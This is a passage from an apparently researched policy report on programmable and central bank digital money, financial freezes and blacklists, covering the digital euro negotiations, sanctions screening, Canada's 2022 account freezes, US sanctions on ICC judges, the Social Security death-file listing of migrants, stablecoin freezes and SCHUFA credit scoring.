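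A commercial bank now owes the customer the money, but the central bank can still set the system's technical rules and see payments on it. This weakens arguments that control comes from the legal claim.

### Documented use and rumours of political use

No well-documented case appears to exist of the Chinese government using the digital yuan to stop people from buying train tickets or food because of their opinions, although the story is common outside China. Writers who tell it usually combine the Shenzhen handouts with separate Chinese blacklists, which work through courts, ticket sellers and ordinary banks.

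The lack of a known case is only moderately reassuring, since Chinese journalists and lawyers have little freedom to expose one. Officials have also misused other digital systems for political ends. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou turned the Covid health codes of 1,317 bank depositors red, which restricted their movements. Many of the depositors had been trying to recover frozen savings. The city later punished five officials. It is reasonable to worry that officials could misuse a payment system in the same way. But the Zhengzhou officials didn't need a digital currency to do this, and the Chinese state can already order banks to freeze accounts.

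The programs China has announced restrict a particular gift, subsidy or prepayment. Restricting all of a person's money would be very different. Good evidence that a restriction was political would include an affected wallet, the order behind the restriction, and a link between that order and what the person had said or done.

### Earmarked public spending in Kazakhstan and Russia

Kazakhstan has used its digital currency, the digital tenge, to track public money through chains of contractors. Officials mark the money for a project, and the system checks that each payment fits that purpose. An early use was for a railway line between Dostyk and Moiynty. Russia's treasury began making some federal payments in digital rubles in October 2025, partly to make public money easier to trace.

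These projects restrict contractors and public bodies, so the objections to restricting a poor family's spending hardly apply. A company building a railway has no good claim to spend the steel budget on something else. But if the system refuses a legitimate payment, the company may be unable to pay its workers. Corrupt officials can also approve an inflated invoice that meets every condition. The marked money can be traced to whoever received it, but someone still has to check that the steel was delivered.

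### When is it worth restricting what people buy?

Labelling money for food seems to make people spend more of it on food, at least in the American food stamp program. Hastings and Shapiro (2018) studied grocery purchases and estimated that households spent 50 to 60 cents of each extra dollar of food stamps on food at home, compared with about 10 cents of each extra dollar of cash. In theory, restricting a modest voucher to food shouldn't change much, because a family that already spends $150 a week on food can use a $100 voucher for the first $100 and spend the freed cash on anything.

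Restricting what a family can buy may not help it, since it might have had a better use for the money, such as fixing a car. Defenders of restrictions reply that some recipients would spend the cash on alcohol and that their children would suffer. However, Evans and Popova (2017) reviewed 19 studies of cash transfers, mostly in developing countries, and found that the transfers generally did not increase spending on alcohol or tobacco. Particular families or towns may still have serious trouble, but the finding suggests that a rule covering everyone on a benefit will mostly restrict people who don't have the problem.

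A better argument for earmarking is that voters who object to giving poor people cash may be willing to give them food. Suppose a legislature would approve a $100 food voucher but only $70 in cash. A recipient who values the voucher as much as $80 in cash is better off with it, even though she would prefer $100 in cash. But this argument works only if the restriction gets people more aid than they would otherwise receive. Australia applied its cards to benefits people were already getting, and spent more public money to do so.

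Some people get around restrictions by selling their benefits at a discount. A woman who sells a $100 voucher for $50 because her rent is due loses half its value to the buyer. The Agriculture Department has estimated that recipients illegally exchange about one and a half cents of each dollar of food stamps for cash. A digital voucher tied to a person's phone is harder to sell, which protects the program's budget. But the recipient can still buy groceries with it and resell them, and may lose even more that way.

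Digital money can reduce the embarrassment of using a restricted card. Australian officials redesigned the SmartCard partly because of evidence that people felt ashamed using the easily recognised BasicsCard, and a voucher on a phone can look like any other payment. But software also makes it easy to restrict more kinds of spending for more people. George and colleagues warn that limits on use would make a currency less trustworthy and less interchangeable, since a dollar that works only in some shops is worth less than one that works everywhere.

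Some people want the restrictions. A card that can't be used to withdraw cash gives them a reason to refuse a relative who keeps demanding money, and it may help someone trying to stop gambling. Australia could keep its cards for the about 2,600 people who have volunteered for them and let the other 30,000 decide whether they want one.

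## The digital euro: a ban on programmable money and a dispute over who may use it

Recipients can spend India's digital-rupee coupons only on grain. The European Union is negotiating a law that would forbid such restrictions in its own retail central bank digital currency, the digital euro. The European Central Bank (ECB) hopes to be ready to issue it in 2029. Nobody can use it yet, so the evidence consists of draft laws and technical plans.

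The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft of the digital euro law in June 2023. The Council, which represents national governments, and the elected Parliament have each amended it and must now agree on one text.

### How a payment would work

People who wanted digital euros would open an account with a provider, either a bank or a payment company, and would have no contract with the central bank that issued the money. Under the Council of the European Union's *Single currency Package* (2025), the governments' version of the law, they would still own their digital euros if the provider went bankrupt. Basic services would be free for consumers.

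When a user pays online in digital euros, her payment provider sends the payment to a system run by the central banks, which settles it within seconds. To pay offline, she first loads money onto a phone or card that her provider has registered, then holds it near the shop's device. The two devices update their balances without connecting to the central system. If she loses her device, she loses the money on it.

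The drafts give different parties different powers over the two kinds of payment:

| | Online payment | Offline payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her provider | Sees the payment; can refuse it or freeze the account | Sees her load and unload the device, but not what she buys; can refuse to load it |
| Central banks | Settle the payment using codes that should not reveal her name | Do not see the purchase |
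| Police and other authorities | Can obtain the provider's records and order a freeze, within the law | Can obtain the loading records or seize the device |

If a user loads €100 for offline payments and spends €12 of it at a pharmacy, her provider knows about the €100 but not about the pharmacy. A shop could undo this privacy by accepting only online payments, so the Council would let customers choose between online and offline payment wherever a shop has to accept digital euros.

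The central banks could neither pay nor charge interest on digital euros. This rules out a negative interest rate, which would shrink people's balances.

### What the ban covers

The Council's text bars the digital euro from being programmable money, which it describes as units that "can only be used for buying specific types of goods or services" or that expire. The Commission had proposed the same ban in 2023, with a definition based on fungibility, which means that all euros are interchangeable. *Europe's digital euro heads to last stage of negotiations* (2026), a comparison of the Council's and Parliament's positions by the law firm Freshfields, does not list the ban among the main open disputes.

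The law would allow programmable payments, which it calls conditional payments. Examples include insurance charged by use and a machine that pays for its own spare parts. Users could also reserve money for a later payment.

This distinction could be hard to apply to someone on benefits. Suppose a city pays a woman €600 a month towards her rent, but only if she agrees to an automatic payment of €600 to her landlord when the money arrives. Every euro is still fungible, and she has formally agreed to the terms, but she can spend the money only on rent. Under the Council's text, conditional payments should not have programmable money as their "object or effect", which might rule out the city's scheme. However, this wording is in a recital, an explanatory paragraph that helps judges interpret an EU law's binding articles, so its force would depend on how they read those articles.

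The ban applies only to digital euros. A European government could still restrict bank deposits, as Australia did with welfare money, if national law allowed it.

### Who could remove the ban

Repealing the ban would require a Commission proposal, a majority in Parliament and a qualified majority of euro-area governments, so neither the ECB nor a single government could do it alone. The EU is using the same procedure to pass the law, and that has already taken more than three years. The ban would therefore protect people well against a government that wanted to restrict their spending quickly, but less well against a lasting political majority, which could repeal it without unanimity or a change to the EU treaties.

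The technology would be a smaller obstacle. To settle an online payment, the system has to find the account and check the balance, and the provider knows who is receiving the money. Card companies already use merchant codes to block some kinds of purchase. If the law changed, engineers could probably add similar rules without building a new currency. Offline payments would be harder to restrict because the new rules would first have to reach each device, perhaps through a software update or when its owner next loaded money.

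### Holding limits

Every version of the law would limit how many digital euros a person can hold, to protect bank deposits. Suppose the limit is €3,000 and a woman with €2,800 in digital euros receives another €500. She keeps €200 of it as digital euros, and the other €300 goes to her ordinary bank account if she has authorised such transfers. If she then buys a laptop for €3,400, the remaining €400 comes from her bank account.

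Software would enforce the limit on how many digital euros a person can hold. The limit does not make the digital euro programmable money in the legal sense, because it doesn't depend on what the holder buys and the euros stay fungible. For most people it would be a minor nuisance. But the law would also let people hold digital euros without an ordinary bank account, and they would have no account to move money into when they exceeded the limit.

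Enforcing the limits also requires data. Each person has one limit, which she can divide among several providers, so someone has to check that the parts don't exceed the total. The Commission's proposal would let the central banks run a single access point for this information. In October 2023, the EU's data protection authorities asked for a clearer justification for the access point.

The Council and Parliament disagree about who should set the overall ceiling:

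| | Commission, 2023 | Council, 2025 | Parliament, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the ceiling | ECB | Council, on an ECB recommendation | Commission, on an ECB recommendation |
| Holdings by companies | ECB decides | ECB decides, possibly zero | Almost none |
| Shops' duty to accept digital euros | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions by type and size | Yes, with wider exceptions for small firms |
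| Basis for capping fees | Providers' costs or fees for comparable payments, whichever is lower | Card fees for up to ten years, then costs | Fees for comparable digital payments, possibly permanently |

Agence Europe's *MEPs set to take position on digital euro regulatory framework* quotes an anonymous critic who thought the ECB alone should decide the ceiling because it was a matter of financial stability. The Council would review the ceiling at least every two years. Under all three versions, the ceiling could change without a new law, so users would have less protection against a lower ceiling than against programmable money.

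### From the Commission's draft to the talks of November 2026

Fernando Navarrete, Parliament's lead negotiator, at first wanted to allow an online digital euro only if no private payment service covered the whole euro area. An offline-only version would have been much closer to cash. Euronews (2026) reported that Parliament's negotiators agreed in March 2026 to support both versions. Data protection and holding limits were still in dispute at the end of April, according to *Das sind die strittigen Fragen beim Digitalen Euro* (Pitz, 2026).

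The European Parliament's economics committee adopted its position on 23 June by 43 votes to 14, with one abstention. Three right-wing groups challenged the decision to open talks with the Council, so the full Parliament voted on 9 July and backed the talks by 416 votes to 169, with 22 abstentions. Bonini (2026) reports in *Euro digitale, il Parlamento dice 'sì'* that the first meeting was due on 13 July.

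On 19 November, the negotiators stopped without an agreement at 4.30 in the morning, after more than 14 hours of talks. Coinlabs' *Euro digitale, l'UE rinvia l'accordo sulle regole* (2026), an Italian article that credits the news agency ANSA, reported that they had not settled who could have access to the digital euro. They had also discussed how to divide the costs among banks, payment companies and shops. They decided to meet again, but no agreement appears to have been announced by 3 December. The ECB's target of a 2029 launch depends on the EU adopting the law by the end of 2026, so a long delay would probably postpone it.

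### People whom a foreign government has sanctioned

The dispute over access concerns people who are on another country's sanctions list but not the EU's. They include judges of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, whom the United States has sanctioned.

The Council's text would require providers to check their users against the EU's own asset-freeze lists at least once a day, instead of checking the names on each payment. Payment checks now flag a very large number of payments, most of them wrongly. Banks can't investigate a flag in the few seconds allowed for an instant payment, so they reject the payment. With daily customer checks, fewer people should have payments refused because they share a name with someone on a list.

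But the text also says that the daily checks do not prevent providers from complying with other sanctions, which seems broad enough to include American ones. Every provider might then refuse an account to a judge who has broken no EU law, because banks fear American penalties or losing access to dollars. Sky TG24's *Euro digitale, dalle norme anti-Usa ai servizi base gratis* (2026) reported that the committee's deal in Parliament included rules against US sanctions.

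The EU wants the digital euro partly to reduce its dependence on American card companies, as BNN Bloomberg's *Digital euro clears key hurdle* (2026) explains. The judge's payments would not have to pass through Visa or Mastercard, but she would still need a provider. The ban on programmable money wouldn't help her, because her problem is getting an account, not restrictions on what its euros can buy. The offline version wouldn't help either, since a provider has to register and load the device. She also couldn't open an account with the ECB, which will not offer them to individuals. This helps keep users' identities from the central bank, but it leaves users dependent on companies that can refuse them.

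The EU could order providers to accept her, but a bank with American business would have to disobey either the EU or the United States. A public body with no such business could serve her at less risk. The Commission's 2023 draft already required governments to designate bodies, such as post offices or local authorities, to serve people without bank accounts. Extending that duty to cover people under foreign sanctions might be easier than forcing every bank to take the risk.

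### The pilot planned for 2027

The ECB has continued its technical work during the negotiations. On 2 December it published its *Digital euro progress report* (2026), which covers the year to October. According to The Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to digital euro with 2027 pilot plans revealed* (2026), a pilot is due to start in the second half of 2027, with staff of the ECB and 19 national central banks as users. They will use a "beta digital euro" with 36 providers and merchants in shops, online and on mobile phones. The beta will not be legal tender, so merchants outside the pilot won't have to accept it.

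Central bank employees have regular salaries, and nearly all of them will have bank accounts and valid identity documents. The pilot can test whether payments go through, but it will provide little evidence of how often providers turn away a homeless person or a recent migrant. Parliament wants to require the ECB to report on the pilot's results. That report would be more useful if the ECB also tested the system with people who have trouble opening accounts.

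### Fears of surveillance and the ECB's replies

Critics in Parliament and business worry that the digital euro could let the state watch people's payments. Some also fear that a later government could use it to control what people buy. The ECB replies that it could not identify individual users, that offline payments would have privacy similar to cash, and that the digital euro would never be programmable money. An ECB official again dismissed the privacy fears at a technology conference in Lisbon in November, according to Euronews' *Lagarde's early exit will not delay the digital euro, ECB says* (2026).

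These replies are more convincing about the ECB than about other parties. A provider would see online payments much as a bank sees card payments now, and authorities could demand its records. Anyone who obtained both the central banks' coded records and the providers' customer lists could match payments to names. The safeguards meant to keep the two apart depend on the law and on the organisations that hold the data.

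As a partial remedy, the EU's data protection authorities suggested in 2023 that nobody should trace online payments below a certain threshold for anti-money-laundering purposes. The Council's text instead keeps the usual anti-money-laundering rules for online payments and relaxes them only for offline ones.

The digital euro's effect on a person's privacy would depend on how they pay now and which version they use. Switching from a bank card to the offline version would increase their privacy, while switching from cash to the online version would greatly reduce it.

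### The companion law on cash

For that reason, the survival of cash matters at least as much as the digital euro's own safeguards. In 2023, the Commission proposed a separate law to protect cash. Shops would generally have to accept it, and governments would have to make sure people could get it. The Commission would have let shops refuse cash in good faith for legitimate reasons, such as when a customer offers a banknote far larger than the bill.

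Il Sole 24 Ore reported that the Council's version exempts distance sales and unattended machines from the duty to accept cash. The Council also wants governments to plan for failures of electronic payment systems.

The cash law would preserve an alternative for everyday shopping, because a person whose account is frozen can still buy food if she has banknotes or someone gives her some. It wouldn't help her receive a salary or benefits, which employers and agencies usually pay into accounts. She also can't pay an online shop with banknotes, and from July 2027 a separate EU law will forbid businesses to accept more than €10,000 in cash for a purchase.

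### The American prohibition

The United States has banned a retail CBDC instead of limiting what it can do. In January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that barred federal agencies from establishing, issuing or promoting a CBDC unless the law required it. In July, the House of Representatives voted 219 to 210 for a bill to stop the Federal Reserve from issuing one. The Senate had not passed the bill by the end of 2025, so the ban still rested on the order, which a later president could revoke. The Federal Reserve had already said in 2022 that it would not proceed without clear support from Congress and the president.

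According to Bloomberg Government's *EU Governments Agree on Digital Euro in Key Step for Project* (2025), the administration has instead promoted stablecoins, digital tokens that private companies issue and promise to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. *Lagarde Hands Digital Euro Next Steps to EU Lawmakers* (Oramas, 2025) mentions the GENIUS Act, a US law from July 2025 that supports stablecoins. The act requires issuers to be able to freeze or destroy tokens when lawfully ordered to.

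The best argument for the American approach is that a later government can't misuse a payment system that nobody has built. The EU plans to build the system and rely on its lawmakers to keep the ban on programmable money in place. But the American prohibition doesn't limit government power over other kinds of digital money. The government can still order banks and stablecoin issuers to freeze people's money, and states can still restrict what people buy with food stamps.

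## Cutting named people off from money: protesters, court officials and migrants

Governments can already cut people off from money, without making it programmable, by putting their names on lists that banks must check. Sanctions lists, the most developed of these, were meant for people such as terrorists and arms dealers, but the checks work the same way on anyone listed.

### From a listed name to a blocked payment

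The US Treasury's main sanctions list gives a person's name and known aliases and, where the Treasury has them, details such as a date of birth or passport number. Banks load the list into screening software, which typically works like this:

1. The software compares the names of the bank's customers, and often of the people they pay, with every name on the list.
2. It scores how similar two names are. If the score is above a threshold chosen by the bank, it raises an alert and holds the payment.
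3. An analyst compares other details, such as dates of birth, and releases the payment if they don't match.
4. If the match is real, the bank blocks the money and reports it. The money still belongs to the listed person, but she can't use it.

A common way to score the similarity of two names is to count how many letters would have to change. Turning "Mohammed Hassan" into "Muhammad Hasan" takes three changes in 15 characters, so the names are 80 per cent alike. A bank with a threshold of 85 per cent would miss a man listed under the first spelling who used the second. A threshold of 75 per cent would catch him, along with many unrelated people.

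As with fraud scores, nearly all alerts are wrong because so few customers are on any list. If 100 of a bank's 10 million customers are listed, flagging one in a thousand of the others produces about 10,000 false alerts.

Some companies skip the third step. In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because the credit bureau TransUnion had reported him as a possible match for the Treasury's list. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. In about seven months, it put similar alerts in the files of 8,185 people. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that only the 1,853 whose alerts TransUnion had sent to a business could sue for damages.

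Banks also have a financial reason to refuse more people than the law requires. American law can penalise a bank for serving a listed person even if the bank didn't know who she was. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty was about $378,000 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that was more. If an account earns a bank $200 a year and carries a one in 1,000 chance each year of a $378,000 penalty, the expected loss is $378 a year, so the bank would save money by closing the account. Regulators rarely punish a bank for turning away a harmless customer.

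Someone whose name only resembles one on a sanctions list can usually clear herself with a passport, though the alert may recur at her next bank. In the United States, a person who really is on the list can petition the Treasury to remove her, but it has no deadline to decide. She can also sue, but judges mostly defer to the government on foreign policy. EU courts have been more willing to annul listings for lack of evidence, although governments can list the person again for new reasons. Her money normally stays blocked while she challenges the listing.

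### The Canadian freezes of February 2022

For about three weeks in early 2022, "Freedom Convoy" protesters, many of them opposed to Covid restrictions, blocked streets in central Ottawa with trucks. Others jammed border crossings. On 14 February the government invoked the Emergencies Act for the first time since it became law in 1988.

An order made the next day required banks, insurers and payment companies to stop dealing with anyone taking part, directly or indirectly, in the banned assemblies. The companies did not need a court order, and customers could not sue them for complying. Police supplied most of the names, but the companies also had to search their own records for participants.

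Banks froze about 280 accounts holding about 8 million Canadian dollars, including $3.8 million in one payment company's account. Most people got their accounts back within about a week, as the protests ended, and the government revoked the emergency on 23 February. Rumours spread that small donors' accounts had been frozen, but the police said they had never given banks a list of donors.

This was deliberate coercion, since the government froze people's money to make them leave. But the order did not explain how a protester who had gone home could prove it and get his account unfrozen. It also affected people who had never protested, such as spouses who shared a frozen account.

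The Public Order Emergency Commission, a mandatory inquiry, concluded in early 2023 that the government had met the very high legal standard for using the act. Its head, the judge Paul Rouleau, reached that conclusion reluctantly. He largely accepted the freezes but criticised the lack of a clear way to end them.

The courts disagreed with him about the emergency. In January 2024 the Federal Court judge Richard Mosley ruled that no national emergency had justified using the act, and three appeal judges unanimously upheld the ruling in January 2026, according to paNOW's *Lower courts’ reasoning ‘neuters’ Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). The courts also found violations of free expression and of the right against unreasonable search and seizure, according to an advocacy group's statement in Canada Free Press, *Justice Centre disappointed Supreme Court will hear Emergencies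 Act appeal*. Mosley objected to the freezes mainly because banks did not have to meet any objective standard before freezing an account.

The government argues that the judges used hindsight instead of asking whether officials acted reasonably on what they knew at the time. The Supreme Court agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the government's appeal (Bronskill, 2026, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*). The protesters had their money back nearly two years before the first ruling. Court review can discourage another freeze, but it can't do much for people whose accounts were frozen for such a short time.

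Judges can also act quickly when a government asks them first. On 10 February, four days before the emergency, an Ontario court froze donations made to the convoy through the fundraising site GiveSendGo. But that order covered one large fund, and it is less clear that a court could have dealt with hundreds of separate accounts in a few days.

### American sanctions on the International Criminal Court

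The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. The United States is not a member and objects to the Court's investigations of Americans and Israelis. President Trump authorised sanctions on ICC officials in February 2025, and the US had sanctioned thirteen judges and prosecutors before it sanctioned the Court itself, according to the ICC's *The ICC strongly rejects US sanctions against the institution*.

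The French judge Nicolas Guillou, sanctioned in August 2025 after helping to authorise an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, described the effects to Le Monde. American companies such as Amazon and PayPal closed his accounts. Expedia cancelled his booking at a hotel in France within hours. His bank cards stopped working because they ran on American networks, and some European banks also refused to serve him. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost her credit cards and the e-books she had bought. The prosecutor, Karim Khan, lost access to his Microsoft email account, although Microsoft denied cutting off services to the Court.

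American sanctions directly bind American people and companies. A Dutch bank can legally hold euros for a French judge, but it may drop him as a customer anyway, because it probably needs to move dollars through New York and the US can sanction those who give a listed person material support. The software correctly identified people the US had listed for their work as judges and prosecutors.

On 9 October 2026 the US sanctioned the International Criminal Court as an institution. *'Piece by piece'* (Quell, 2026) reports that the sanctions cut the Court off from American financial services, technology companies and dollars, and give American businesses six months to end their dealings with it. The Court may then have trouble paying its staff. The Trust Fund for Victims (2026), which delivers reparations to victims of crimes the Court has tried, warned that the sanctions could disrupt the financial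 channels it depends on. Three judges are suing the US government to overturn the sanctions on them personally and the order behind those sanctions, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

The EU's main legal response would be its Blocking Statute, which forbids European companies to comply with foreign sanctions listed in its annex. Members of the European Parliament from across the political spectrum have called for its use, according to Euronews' *MEPs urge EU to shield International Criminal Court from US sanctions* (2026). Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, argues that the European Commission should activate it before the six months run out, around 9 April 2027.

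In 2018 the EU applied the statute to renewed American sanctions on Iran, but large European companies left Iran anyway. The EU's highest court strengthened the statute in 2021 by shifting the burden of proof. If good evidence suggests that a company dropped a customer to comply with the sanctions, the company must now prove that it had another reason. But a bank may still risk a European lawsuit rather than lose access to dollars.

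Another response is to use banks with less exposure to the United States. In their joint appeal, *EU* (2026), Amnesty International and the human rights federation FIDH asked for the Court to have an account at the European Central Bank, whose statute allows accounts for international organisations. For sanctioned individuals, they proposed a group of publicly owned banks with little American business. These steps don't depend on the separate talks about sanctioned users of the digital euro, but they would not restore an Amazon account or make a Visa card work.

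### Living migrants in a file of the dead

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) issues the numbers people need to work legally and usually to open a bank account. It also keeps a Death Master File, which banks, employers, landlords and other agencies check to stop anyone from using a dead person's identity.

On 7 April 2025 Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, asked the Social Security Administration to stop "convicted criminals" and "suspected terrorists" who were in the country illegally from using Social Security numbers. The law provided no way to withdraw a number, so the acting commissioner, Leland Dudek, renamed the agency's death file the "Ineligible Master File". He wrote that the "financial lives" of the people on it would be "terminated", in an email that the agency later released (Social Security Administration, 2025).

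The next day, the agency added about 6,100 living people to the file, though some reports give 6,300. The White House described the aim more broadly than Noem had, saying that removing the financial incentive to stay would encourage people to "self-deport", according to an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner (2025).

The White House also said that everyone on the list had links to crime or terrorism, but gave no evidence. The list included a 13-year-old, and staff who checked some of the youngest people found no criminal records, according to the Daily Herald's *Trump administration overrode Social Security staff to list immigrants as dead*, reprinted from The Washington Post. Many of those listed had entered the country legally under programmes that the new administration had ended.

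A person on the file can lose her bank account, credit cards, health cover and legal right to work. CBS News' *Trump administration invalidates Social Security numbers of immigrants* noted that the agency itself had described fixing a wrong report of death as "long and challenging". To correct the record, she has to prove in person at a field office that she is alive, which is frightening for someone the government wants to deport. Nearly three dozen people had done so by 18 April. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many people lost accounts or jobs, or left the country. Brookings' *Immigrants and the Social Security death master file* predicted that many would stay and work off the books because they had family in the United States or faced danger at home.

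The Social Security Administration removed the false death records in early June 2025. It then marked about 6,300 people as "unverified" in another system that banks use to check Social Security numbers, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Social Security Administration misclassifies certain immigrants as dead* (2025). The reversal was therefore incomplete, although being listed as "unverified" is presumably less damaging than being listed as dead.

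No court appears to have ruled on the listing itself. Agency lawyers had advised that recording deaths without evidence was illegal. Unions already suing over access to Social Security data argued that the listing broke a court order, but that order concerned who could see the records. The Supreme Court suspended the later injunction in June 2025.

### Freezing a dollar stablecoin

Stablecoin issuers have an even more direct way to block someone. People can hold these privately issued dollar tokens without a bank, at a blockchain address they control with a secret key. But the program that runs the token usually keeps a list of addresses the issuer has blocked. It checks the list before each transfer, and the transfer fails if the sender or recipient is on it. A blocked holder still has her key and can see her balance, but she can't move the tokens.

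Tether, the company behind the largest dollar stablecoin, can also destroy blocked tokens and issue replacements to someone else, such as a theft victim. It froze about $3.3 billion at more than 7,000 addresses between 2023 and 2025, according to the analytics firm AMLBot. Over the same period Circle, the second-largest issuer, froze about $109 million at fewer than 400 addresses. The gap is probably due in part to Tether's greater willingness to freeze tokens at the request of police.

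A wallet address has no spelling variants, so software can match it exactly. A freeze can still affect the wrong people, because the address may belong to an exchange that holds tokens for many customers.

America's GENIUS Act, which takes effect no later than 18 January 2027, requires stablecoin issuers to freeze, seize or destroy tokens when a court or an authorised federal agency orders it. The order must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision and be open to review or appeal. The law doesn't require a judge to approve each freeze in advance, so the holder may first learn of one when a payment fails.

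Issuers used to have more room to disagree. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of digital tokens. Circle froze the listed addresses at once, while Tether declined to act without a direct request from law enforcement. An appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, so Tether's refusal looks better in hindsight. Under the GENIUS Act, issuers can still challenge an order in court, but they can't ignore it.

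### Does software remove the official who could refuse?

A government that wanted to impoverish thousands of people once needed many others to cooperate, including clerks and bank tellers, and some of them would have refused or told a journalist. The worry is that software makes their cooperation unnecessary.

The death file is the best test because we have an unusually detailed account of who objected. Jeremiah Schofield, a senior Social Security executive, gave it in a whistleblower disclosure that Senators Blumenthal and Warren (2026) published. His office refused the request to record the 6,100 deaths because it had no evidence that anyone had died. While he and his colleagues looked for a legal alternative, someone in the chief information officer's department entered the deaths anyway, all dated 8 March 2025. The agency's systems copied them to the death file overnight. Schofield's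 office found out when field offices began calling about living people recorded as dead.

Another executive, Greg Pearre, told the chief information officer that the plan was illegal and cruel. Security guards walked Pearre out of the building two days after the listing.

This supports much of the argument. Nobody at the banks had to agree to punish a migrant, or even know about it, because they saw only a record of a death. The only people whose refusal still mattered were the few who could edit one database, and their superiors could bypass them. Staff had warned in February that anyone with the right permissions could mark a person as dead without proof. They proposed requiring proof, but management never introduced the requirement.

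Other staff also checked the list overnight, under pressure from the chief information officer, who said the White House was calling. He had threatened to give the work to someone from DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, if they all refused. The staff flagged about 40 records with mismatched details and cleared the rest.

Refusing seems to have worked better the second time. In late April 2025, according to Schofield, the Department of Homeland Security sent a list of 2.7 million more people to mark as dead. A colleague checked a random sample of 25 and found that all were alive and only two seemed to need further checks on whether they were in the country legally. Even allowing for the small sample, this suggests about 2 million or more people on the list were in the country lawfully. Schofield refused to proceed and asked for a corrected list. As far as he knew, his agency had not marked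 the 2.7 million as dead when he left in October.

Schofield is the only named witness to much of this. The Daily Herald's *Trump officials planned to mark 2.7 million living people as dead* reported that the agency told The Washington Post it did not add the 2.7 million names. That fits his account but doesn't confirm that his refusal was the reason. The first list had also drawn bad publicity by then, and senior officials may have changed their minds.

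The other two cases show that people often cooperate even when they could refuse. Many employees of Canadian banks could have objected to the freezes, but the banks complied within days. European banks comply largely because they fear American penalties, and a manager who wanted to keep a judge as a customer would have to persuade the legal department. Automation makes coercion easier and reduces the number of people who can obstruct it. Automation matters most for orders that many employees would find shocking, and much less for orders that look routine or come with a credible threat.

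### What a central ledger would add

In all three cases, Canada or the United States used ordinary banks, payment companies or identity records. Neither country needed a CBDC, so a ban on CBDCs would not have protected the protesters, the judges or the migrants. A CBDC might still make a difference.

Programmable money could make account freezes faster. Canadian police had to send names to many institutions, each of which searched its own records. If a single ledger linked accounts to identities, an operator could freeze every account on a list with one instruction. This would save a few days at most, but that matters in a short protest.

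A central ledger would increase the possible scale of cut-offs less than one might expect, because the records used to identify people are already centralised. The Social Security Administration's *Social Security Corrects Tens of Millions of Files* (2026) says the agency had added 17 million missing dates of death since January 2025. Those changes were meant to correct the records of people who really had died, but they show that the agency can edit records on the scale of the 2.7 million list. The agency also reported stronger controls against mistakes in manual data entry, but these would not necessarily stop a deliberate false entry.

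The more serious concern is that a freeze on CBDC could reach all of a person's money. If she has accounts at three banks and each bank independently has a 90 per cent chance of finding hers, the chance that all three do is only 73 per cent. She could still buy food with money from an account that a small credit union had missed. A search of a central ledger would find all her CBDC wallets, and if wages and benefits came only in CBDC and shops no longer took cash, she would have no other way to pay.

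The designs that central banks are considering mostly do not go this far. The digital euro, for example, would have coded records and a cap on holdings, so the authorities would still have to send a person's name to her payment provider and to any banks that held the rest of her money. Lawmakers could change either feature later.

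## Credit scores and blacklists: Germany's SCHUFA and China's social credit system

A sanctions list shuts out people whom a government has named, whereas a lender usually refuses someone a loan because of her risk score. Mistaken refusals are hard to find, because someone who never gets the loan can't show that she would have repaid it.

### How a credit score is made

A credit agency or lender starts with records of past loans. A statistical method, usually logistic regression, estimates how much each fact about the borrowers, such as a missed payment, changed the odds of repayment. Odds of 30 to 1 mean that 30 borrowers repay for each one who doesn't. Analysts then convert the odds into a score:

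score = offset + factor × ln(odds of repayment)

factor = points that double the odds ÷ ln 2

Suppose a lender wants 600 points to mean odds of 30 to 1, and each additional 20 points to double the odds. The factor is 20 ÷ ln 2, or about 28.9. The offset is 600 − 28.9 × ln 30, or about 502. An applicant with odds of 15 to 1 scores 502 + 28.9 × ln 15, which is 580.

The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so each fact about a borrower can have its own points. If borrowers with no missed payments have four times the odds of otherwise similar borrowers with one, a clean record is worth 40 points. The choice of 600 and 20 doesn't change anyone's place in the ranking.

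| Score | Odds of repayment | Share who repay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 560 | 7.5 to 1 | 88% |
| 580 | 15 to 1 | 94% |
| 590 | 21 to 1 | 95.5% |
| 600 | 30 to 1 | 97% |

A lender with a cutoff of 590 refuses an applicant who scores 580, although about 94 per cent of such borrowers repay. This can make commercial sense if the lender earns €100 on each loan that is repaid and loses €2,100 on each one that isn't, because it then needs 21 repaid loans to cover one default. Of 16 borrowers who score 580, about 15 would repay, so the lender would earn €1,500 and lose €2,100. It would break even if it earned €140 on each repaid loan, so the cutoff depends on the price of the loan as well as on how likely borrowers are to repay.

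### Can a score be a decision?

SCHUFA, a private company, is Germany's best-known credit agency. It holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to the consumer federation vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026). Banks, phone companies and landlords use its scores.

A woman known in court papers as OQ asked SCHUFA for her data after a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but said that the weights were a trade secret and that its customers made the decisions. She complained to the data protection regulator in 2018, lost, and went to court.

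Her case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to give their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

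SCHUFA's position would have left OQ with very little recourse, because the agency could say that it only calculated a number and the bank could say that an employee made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected this division of responsibility in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU also pointed out that a bank generally couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

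The ruling doesn't cover scores that lenders barely use. On the same day, the court also ruled on how long agencies may keep records of people released from their debts by an insolvency court, as SCL's *CJEU rules that two data processing practices by credit information agencies* (2023) reported. Agencies may not keep these records longer than the public register does. SCHUFA used to keep them for three years, although the register deleted them after six months.

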